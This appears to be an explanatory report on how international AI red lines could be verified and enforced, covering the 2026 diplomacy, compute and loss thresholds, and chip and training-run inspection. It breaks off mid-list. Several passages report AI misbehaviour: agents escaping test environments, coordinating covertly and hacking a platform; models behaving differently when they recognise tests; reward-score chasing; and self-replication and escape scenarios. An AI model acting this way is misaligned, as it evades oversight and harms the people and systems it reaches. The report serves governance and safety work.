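# What it would take to verify and enforce international AI red lines

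## The Global Call and its plan for enforcement

AI red lines are prohibitions on certain uses or behaviours of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments would agree on them internationally, and they would apply in all circumstances. Examples include bans on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without permission. The best-known proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025 and asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

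Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the campaign at the UN General Assembly, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. Its three organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank; The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance; and Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories are, or work for, companies that the rules would bind. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as an organisation.

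CeSIA and The Future Society's short petition, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), calls for red lines that are "clear and verifiable" and "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the deadline. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, by means the other parties can trust. Enforcement covers whatever makes parties comply, including the consequences of a breach. For example, inspectors could verify an agreement by counting the chips in a data centre, and a government could enforce it by revoking the owner's licence if the count showed a breach.

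### Uses, behaviours and the terms for checking them

The organisers do not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) gives ten examples of lines that might win broad support. The examples cover both uses, meaning what people and organisations may do with AI, and behaviours, meaning what the systems themselves can do.

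Bans on two of the uses already have some diplomatic backing. One would forbid states to delegate nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to an AI system. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The other would forbid mass surveillance and social scoring, the practice of rating people by their conduct. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 calling for such a ban.

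Among the red lines on AI behaviour, the self-replication line would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The termination principle would prohibit developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of it.

What an inspector has to look for depends on whether a red line bans a use or a behaviour. The same model might be legal in a hospital and illegal in a police surveillance programme, so checking a ban on a use means finding out how an army or a police force uses the model. A ban on a behaviour applies to the model itself. The self-replication example covers any system capable of copying itself, so a developer could breach the ban before any copying had happened. Checking for a breach would therefore require a capability evaluation, in which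 researchers give the model a task, such as copying itself to another computer, and record whether it succeeds.

A model gets most of its abilities from a training run, the computation that produces or improves it. During the run, chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

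No one can measure a model's dangers directly, and the amount of compute used to train it doesn't reveal them. But compute is easier to measure, so lawmakers sometimes use it as a proxy for danger by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The threshold helps only if inspectors know where the chips are. Declared compute is the chips, and their uses, that a state has reported, and undeclared compute is the rest.

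### Three levels and three pillars

No world authority governs AI, so CeSIA and The Future Society expect enforcement to work at several levels. A binding treaty would harmonise the rules, so that a company could not avoid strict rules by moving to another country. National governments would write the treaty into domestic law and create regulators to license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties for violations on their own territory. An international technical body would develop standard audit procedures and independently check whether systems from any company or country comply. The organisers would model this body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They think the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes, which links government testing bodies, could do some of this work.

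The treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification mechanisms, and an independent body appointed by the parties to oversee implementation.

Under this plan, national governments would impose all the penalties. This could be effective against a company whose government wants to stop it, but it is much weaker against a state that breaks the treaty itself or shields its own companies. The international body could report the breach, but the organisers do not specify how the other parties would respond.

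The idea of an IAEA for AI has support in the industry. In its February 2026 newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, the think tank CeSIA quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world may need something like it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further and raised the prospect of a global treaty that China would also sign, with enforcement mechanisms. CeSIA concedes that data centres differ from nuclear facilities in obvious ways but argues that inspectors could adapt some of the nuclear tools.

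### What the organisers had still to work out

Two months after the launch, the campaign had not decided what legal form the red lines would take. The options included a resolution of the UN Security Council or the General Assembly, an agreement within the G7 group of large advanced economies, and a deal between two countries or a small coalition, which might be quicker. The campaign also had no finished treaty language, which would need a procedure for updating technical definitions as the science changed. It needed a way for developers to prove compliance without exposing trade secrets or security-sensitive information. It had not decided how breaches should be handled either, and ideas ranged from taxes to far harsher measures.

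Drawing a line too early was also a risk. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, a language model that now looks harmless. A ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

In December 2025, The Future Society put the problem to 76 experts from 16 countries, who met behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law in London. They included staff of government AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. The Future Society's summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (February 2026), lists ideas that drew notable support but does not present them as a consensus.

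Many of the participants warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification, and they found obstacles in almost every area they discussed:

- **Self-improvement.** AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any limit on the process would look arbitrary.
- **Deception.** A model might behave well under test and pursue other goals elsewhere, in which case current monitoring tools could miss a violation.
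- **Weapons.** An inspector would struggle to tell whether a human operator really weighs a machine's recommendation or just approves it.
- **Compute thresholds.** Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold loses its grip over time.

The political obstacles were at least as large. Participants expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions, and they thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require the United States and China to coordinate.

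For verification, they strongly favoured mandatory testing by independent third parties before a model's release. They also wanted developers to use cryptographic commitments, which create a tamper-proof record of a training run or of a system's limits. A related tool is attestation, in which a device provides a cryptographically signed statement of where it is or what it has computed. Under one proposal, governments would set the safety requirements and license private organisations to audit models against them. A developer that failed an audit could lose its licence to operate.

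The experts disagreed with the petition about how to reach an agreement. Rather than wait for an ambitious treaty, they broadly preferred small steps through existing institutions, such as conditions in government purchasing, sector regulations and model laws that countries could adapt. Several wanted courts to extend existing conventions on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. If the experts are right, a binding treaty would come only after years of groundwork, and the Global Call's deadline for one was never realistic.

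### The timetable for 2026 and what happened

By early December 2026, governments had neither agreed on a set of international AI red lines nor opened treaty negotiations. The organisers' timetable was more modest than their petition. For the end of 2026, the organisers foresaw either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. Even on that timetable, working enforcement would have come later.

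The plan's first milestone was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, where the organisers hoped states would endorse initial red lines. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended and produced a declaration with seven "chakras", or guiding pillars, none of them legally binding. CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" 15 times in the declaration. It partly blamed the United States for the outcome, as the US representative, Michael Kratsios, had repeated that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

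The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states, followed in Geneva in July. The organisers wanted it to end with a document summarising clear and verifiable red lines. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that it instead produced a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" governance system. Participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, but Xinhua's account of the results includes no prohibition. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to a Chinese-language report by Wang and Chen (2026), *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*.

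The organisers had also hoped for a brief on verifiable red lines from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts. In September the panel described something close to a breach of a red line, in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and, in July, hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) includes the episode in its review of the September UN meetings.

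Such incidents drew more government attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate raised AI, compared with only five statements four years earlier. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked governments for the two things the campaign wanted, agreed red lines and independent verification of AI safety, though he has no power to bind them. He directed the request at countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

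Two weeks later, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of Finland's president. They called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the count had reached 21 countries by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The statement comes close to the third level of the organisers' plan, but it names no prohibition for the institution to verify. The United States and China did not sign, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe,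 Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out.

Türkiye's president went further and asked for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan backed calls to pace the most advanced AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", in a statement quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

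The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. After a three-day summit in Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Such a channel helps the two governments talk after an incident, but it does not prohibit anything or give either side a right to inspect the other.

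The G7 route depended on France, which held the group's presidency in 2026 and had announced in February that it would work towards a global consensus on AI safety. On 9 November, the French government published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government posted the text a day later as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and classes it as a diplomatic statement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. Their promise is the closest thing in the year's record to the termination principle, but the Global Call wanted that commitment from states. CeSIA judged that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

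UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His target falls almost a year after the campaign's.

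The next day a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft about AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft concerned the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies, and the European Union objected that it pre-empted a separate UN process. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The count is therefore a poor guide to how states would vote on a prohibition, but they clearly disagree about the UN's role in AI governance.

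The only meeting left on The Future Society's list of opportunities for 2026 was the G20 summit of major economies, which the United States is hosting on 14 and 15 December.

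## Turning a prohibition into a rule that can be checked

Sceptics of the Global Call argue that a rule must describe something an inspector could find, because she has to compare what she finds with what the rule forbids. The petition describes dangers, such as loss of human control, and asks governments to prohibit the worst of them without naming any specific prohibition. Governments can therefore support it while each has a different ban in mind. Their disagreement emerges only when they start drafting, or later, when one accuses another of a breach.

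Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the objection there after the launch, writing, "The central question is what are the lines!" Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, one of the organisers, quoted this in his reply and said the petition was broad on purpose. The FAQ gave examples, and he thought the exact wording had to be settled in a dedicated negotiation. He wrote that naming a specific line in the text "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good.

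This is a good defence of a petition, since few heads of state would sign a page of technical definitions, but a much weaker defence of a rule that has to be enforced. If a small team that wanted red lines could not settle the wording, rival governments will find it harder, and more than a year later those governments have no text. Segerie partly conceded the point, agreeing that the next step was to push for concrete red lines, and he had run a workshop on them that same day.

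In the same discussion, Segerie responded to the complaint that AI offers no natural place to draw a line. He said that the aviation and nuclear industries accept some small chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and could just as well have chosen a limit ten times higher or lower, because what matters is having a threshold at all. He would leave the figures out of the treaty and let a technical body set and update them. He is right that a cut-off can be arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and they work because drivers and police agree on how to measure speed. But there is no agreed way to measure most of the dangers on the FAQ's list.

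### What the drafters have to decide

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, nine AI experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, say that a red line should be clear enough for people to define and measure the forbidden behaviour. That behaviour should be obviously unacceptable, so that a breach means severe harm. The red line should also be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

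Several of their own examples fall short. Defamation law, for instance, differs between countries. The hardest case is advice on weapons of mass destruction, which almost everyone would want to ban. Its effectiveness depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. The same paragraph of chemistry could be useless to a beginner, redundant to an expert and decisive for someone who lacks one step, but an inspector reading the transcript would see the same words each time. António Guterres's version, that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons, is even broader, and Segerie told Habryka that the campaign had not advocated it.

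Drafters first have to choose which act to ban. Developing, deploying, releasing and using a model happen at different times and leave different traces. If a developer puts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, on the internet, the release is easy to see but nobody can reverse it. Deployment can be invisible, because a company can run a model for its own staff without telling anyone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from the second half of 2026. The latest scored 186.3 on the company's version of a capability index, against 179.4 for its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic was already using it internally. A ban on development would cover such a model where a ban on release would not, but only an inspector with access to the data centre could find the breach.

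*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends drawing one boundary around definitely acceptable conduct and another around definitely unacceptable conduct, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. That could take a lot of work for "power-seeking". A model might acquire more computing power to finish a harmless job or to prepare to escape control. The article tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, which seems to cover both cases. Self-replication is easier to identify, because a copy of a model on another machine is a file that someone can find.

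The rule also needs a test and a cut-off, and two of Segerie's candidate lines show how much these can differ. One would prohibit deploying any system with a "non-trivial probability of killing everyone", as judged by an international panel of experts. With no agreed way to calculate that probability, the verdict would depend heavily on who sat on the panel. The other, from OpenAI's own safety framework, would apply if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and could keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had adequate safeguards.

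An auditor could at least try to time that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attempted a related measurement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a high level of access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about what it meant.

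Finally, the drafters must say who has to prove what, and when. For banned uses, Russell and his co-authors expect penalties after the event, as with most rules on human conduct. For banned behaviours, they would often add conditions before deployment, such as a certificate that depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose. The OECD.AI article puts the whole burden of proof on developers, because no fine can reverse a permanent loss of human control. A developer that cannot prove compliance in advance has to redesign the system.

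The article says that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove that their models comply. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to give a quantitative guarantee, and a model that learns by imitating people may also imitate their urge for self-preservation. Taken literally, the rule would keep many current language models off the market. The article accepts this and compares developers to nuclear operators, who must show that a failure is extraordinarily unlikely whether or not they know how to build such a plant. The position is consistent, but governments would have to stop an industry that several of them are racing to lead.

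A developer also has to convince someone other than its own auditor. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. A rival government would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

### Three prohibitions worked through

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is about as universal and as obviously justified as a red line can be, but inspectors could verify very little of it. The ban covers a use of AI, and at the extreme it clearly forbids any state to set up an AI system that can order a launch without a human decision. Inspectors would need to see the software and procedures of nuclear command, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Even a government that showed them could install different software the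 next day. A test might trace every path from the warning sensors to the launch order and require a human action on each one. That would catch a fully automatic system, but it would pass one in which an officer has a few minutes to decide and always follows the machine's advice. Penalties after a launch would be pointless, so states would have to exchange declarations in advance, with no good way to check them.

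How a ban on self-replication would be checked depends on its wording. The Global Call's example bans the ability to self-replicate, which testers would have to look for with a capability evaluation. The World Economic Forum version bans only the act, so a breach occurs when a system copies itself.

Either version needs a cut-off. In the LessWrong discussion, Segerie agreed that a paper had shown self-replication to be possible in principle, but he thought current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. On that view, a rule against any copying, even in a laboratory, would have covered existing models, while one limited to copying across the open internet would not. The developer would have to run the chosen test before deployment, and outside evaluators would repeat it.

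A rule against unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP leaves much less to argue about, because an inspector can calculate a run's size from the chips used and how long they ran. A site whose 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would need about 290 days to reach the limit. An inspector who has counted the chips knows, without knowing anything about the model, that no six-month run at that site broke the rule, provided the developer didn't share the work with another site. The operator would declare each large run before starting it, and the inspector would compare the declaration with the hardware.

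A compute threshold is clear and could apply everywhere, but a large computation is not harmful in itself, and nobody would call it obviously unacceptable. Compute can serve only as a proxy for harm, because a run above the threshold could produce a model that forecasts the weather, while a run below it could produce one that helps to design a weapon.

### What a failed test proves

A capability evaluation may avoid this problem because it measures the dangerous ability itself, but it is better at showing that a model has the ability than that it lacks it. A model that copies itself to another machine even once has shown that it can. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and someone else may later find a better prompt.

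Repeating the test gives only limited assurance. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred straight failures put the rate below about 1 per cent, which could still mean thousands of successes in a million attempts. The calculation also assumes that real attempts resemble the test, but attackers deliberately search for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. For this reason, the OECD.AI article rejects statistical error bounds as sufficient proof.

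Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran automated audits of four Claude models for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores meaning better conduct. Fable 5.2 did best, scoring 2.67 against 3.19 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. It also had the highest score for awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), warned in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he expects this awareness to increase. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

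To allow for the imbalance, a treaty could treat a test that finds something banned as proof of a breach, and a test that finds nothing as grounds for a temporary permit. The permit would lapse when testers get better tools or the developer changes the model.

### Compute, loss and capability scores

If evaluations cannot prove that an ability is absent, drafters may want a proxy as well. They have three main candidates.

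| Proxy | When an inspector could measure it | What she would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during a run | Chip counts and running times | Better algorithms get more ability from the same compute |
| Pretraining loss | During and after the first stage of training | The model and a shared set of unseen text | Ignores later training |
| Capability index | After training | The finished model and a set of benchmarks | Wide margins of error |

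In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

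On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. That milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Loss is attractive for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, it does not top out as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

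The limits would have to come quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, far sooner than diplomats could negotiate a treaty.

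Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do, not the most.

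The same gap shows up over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training, and a cap slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of it.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, however capable it is at everything else. Auditors would notice this, but they might struggle with a change to the training objective that also had a legitimate purpose. Customers don't pay for low loss, as Kaplan observes, so a company can raise its model's loss at almost no cost,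 whereas it would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score on a capability index.

Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. His evidence includes the audits of the four Claude models, in which the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2's awareness of the tests weakens it further.

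The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. The published figures of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't show which model is better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for every developer. They would welcome a loss limit, despite its faults, if the adjudicator were reasonable, because the limit would slow development and later amendments could close the loopholes. But they warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up fast.

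Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators embedded in the companies would check the results. A capability index is closer than loss to what negotiators care about, but it is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty set the limit at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model had crossed it. The score is also available only after training, when someone could already steal the model.

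Compute is the easiest proxy for an outsider to check, but the exchange between the two companies also cast doubt on it. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to define a frontier model. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed most of that year's models from a leading developer. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

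Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This would cover more of the models that matter and more that don't, but better algorithms would eventually make it less effective too. Inspectors could still use a threshold to decide which runs to examine more closely, but they could not assume that a run below it was safe.

Drafters could instead limit all the compute that a developer uses for AI research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for that research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers compute caps to limits on loss because he wants to restrain research as well as training runs. Either kind of compute rule requires accurate figures, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had often overestimated Claude's training compute.

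## Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Suppose governments adopt the 10²⁶ FLOP rule, which would require developers to declare any larger training run in advance and let inspectors monitor it. The inspectors would need access to the chips to get accurate figures.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared compute is doing what its operator says, and that nobody is using a large amount of undeclared compute. A cheat could lie about a run, declare a forbidden run openly and hope that nobody notices, do secret work on declared chips, or use undeclared chips, and will choose whichever is least likely to be caught. A system that catches 95 per cent of false declarations but only 10 per cent of hidden data centres therefore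 has a detection rate of about 10 per cent in practice.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start with a registry in which each state lists its data centres and the AI chips in them. They would then visit to check the identity of a random sample of chips. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had moved chips in or out. Scher and Thiergart (2024) think states could do this in less than a year with existing technology. They wrote their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The registry and inspections would not show what the chips had computed.

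Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and trace it through every sale until someone destroys it.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. Servers at known locations would send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer from the expected place. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing so.

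### Checking a declared run

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and records the data and settings used between them. Inspectors pick some of the intervals between checkpoints at random, rerun them on a computer cluster that both sides trust, and see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. If the developer had faked 5 per cent of the intervals, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake.

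This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct one that survives the test, and nobody has a complete set of checks against this. Rival states also lack a computing cluster they both trust. The developer would want proof that the cluster couldn't leak the model, and the inspectors would want proof that nobody had tampered with the cluster's chips.

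Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips or servers, would make it harder to rewrite the record afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design for rival states in which the taps reduce the data to hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone altered the original. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later challenge the operator to feed a random sample of the original data into a sealed computing environment, which checks it against the hashes and releases only the information that both sides agreed to disclose. The design could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. Its target cost is under 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1 per cent.

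Baker and colleagues are less confident about adding taps to existing machines. Some of the fastest connections between AI chips run through proprietary hardware or sit in the same package as the chip, so capturing all the traffic would require redesigned equipment. Taps placed further away would record only some of the traffic, and inspectors would have to rely more on repeating the chips' computations.

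Even a perfect repetition shows only that the declared run took place. The same chips may also have done other work, which power sensors could help detect. Inspectors would estimate from the electricity used how much the chips had computed, then subtract the declared work. A large remainder would suggest a secret run. The estimate is rough, partly because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference could be repeated calculations or hidden work.

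They also suggest using sensors without permanent access to the code. Inspectors would read the code once, while the chips ran an approved program, and record the pattern of power use and network traffic. After that, they would return only if the pattern changed.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a chatbot only has to send its users text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips and limit the flow of data between pods. The operator could still run a chatbot, and the inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But the limits could severely impair permitted services that handle images or video, and would no longer prevent large training runs if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

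AI chips could provide the most precise record. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software, could make each chip sign a certificate of the code and data it used. The UK AI Security Institute has already used related technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind, and a manufacturer usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sealing existing chips in tamper-proof boxes, each with a small, secure processor to monitor them, might be cheaper.

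### Looking for hidden sites

Satellite photographs can show a data centre under construction, and thermal images can show that one is running. Analysts can also look for unexplained demand on the power grid. None of these methods reliably distinguishes AI chips from ordinary servers, so analysts would still need to decide which buildings to inspect.

A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how long their list might be. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁴ would need only about 290. Scher and Thiergart say 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 35. They cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A serious inspectorate could investigate 500 sites, though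 the work would be laborious.

Better algorithms would soon make the list much longer. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the hardware needed to match the abilities of today's 10²⁶ FLOP model shrinks quickly:

| | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 29,000 | 35 megawatts |
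| After one year | 4,800 | 6 megawatts |
| After two years | 800 | 1 megawatt |

Thousands of data centres, possibly tens of thousands, use more than 1 megawatt. A state could also spread the chips over several smaller sites. This would make training less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat could still do it. They use an older estimate of threefold progress a year, which would reduce the number of chips needed to about 3,200 after two years, still a small number for inspectors to find.

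The 800-chip run would use less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a treaty with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would not forbid it. If negotiators lowered the limit to cover such runs, the chip registry would have to become far more accurate. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A gap of 29,000 chips in the registry would be about 0.7 per cent of those shipments, and a gap of 800 would be 0.02 per cent.

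Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably can't enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments could prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap. Restrictions on making and buying chips could give governments more time, but would have serious drawbacks.

A hidden site also needs staff, and some of them may reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A treaty could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymity and financial rewards. Interviewers could check employees' accounts for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the suspected state's cooperation. These methods can start without new hardware, but their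 success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Fewer people will need to know as AI does more of the engineering.

### Six layers that should fail separately

No single method is reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues combine them into six layers:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps
3. power and other physical sensors, combined with repeated samples of the work
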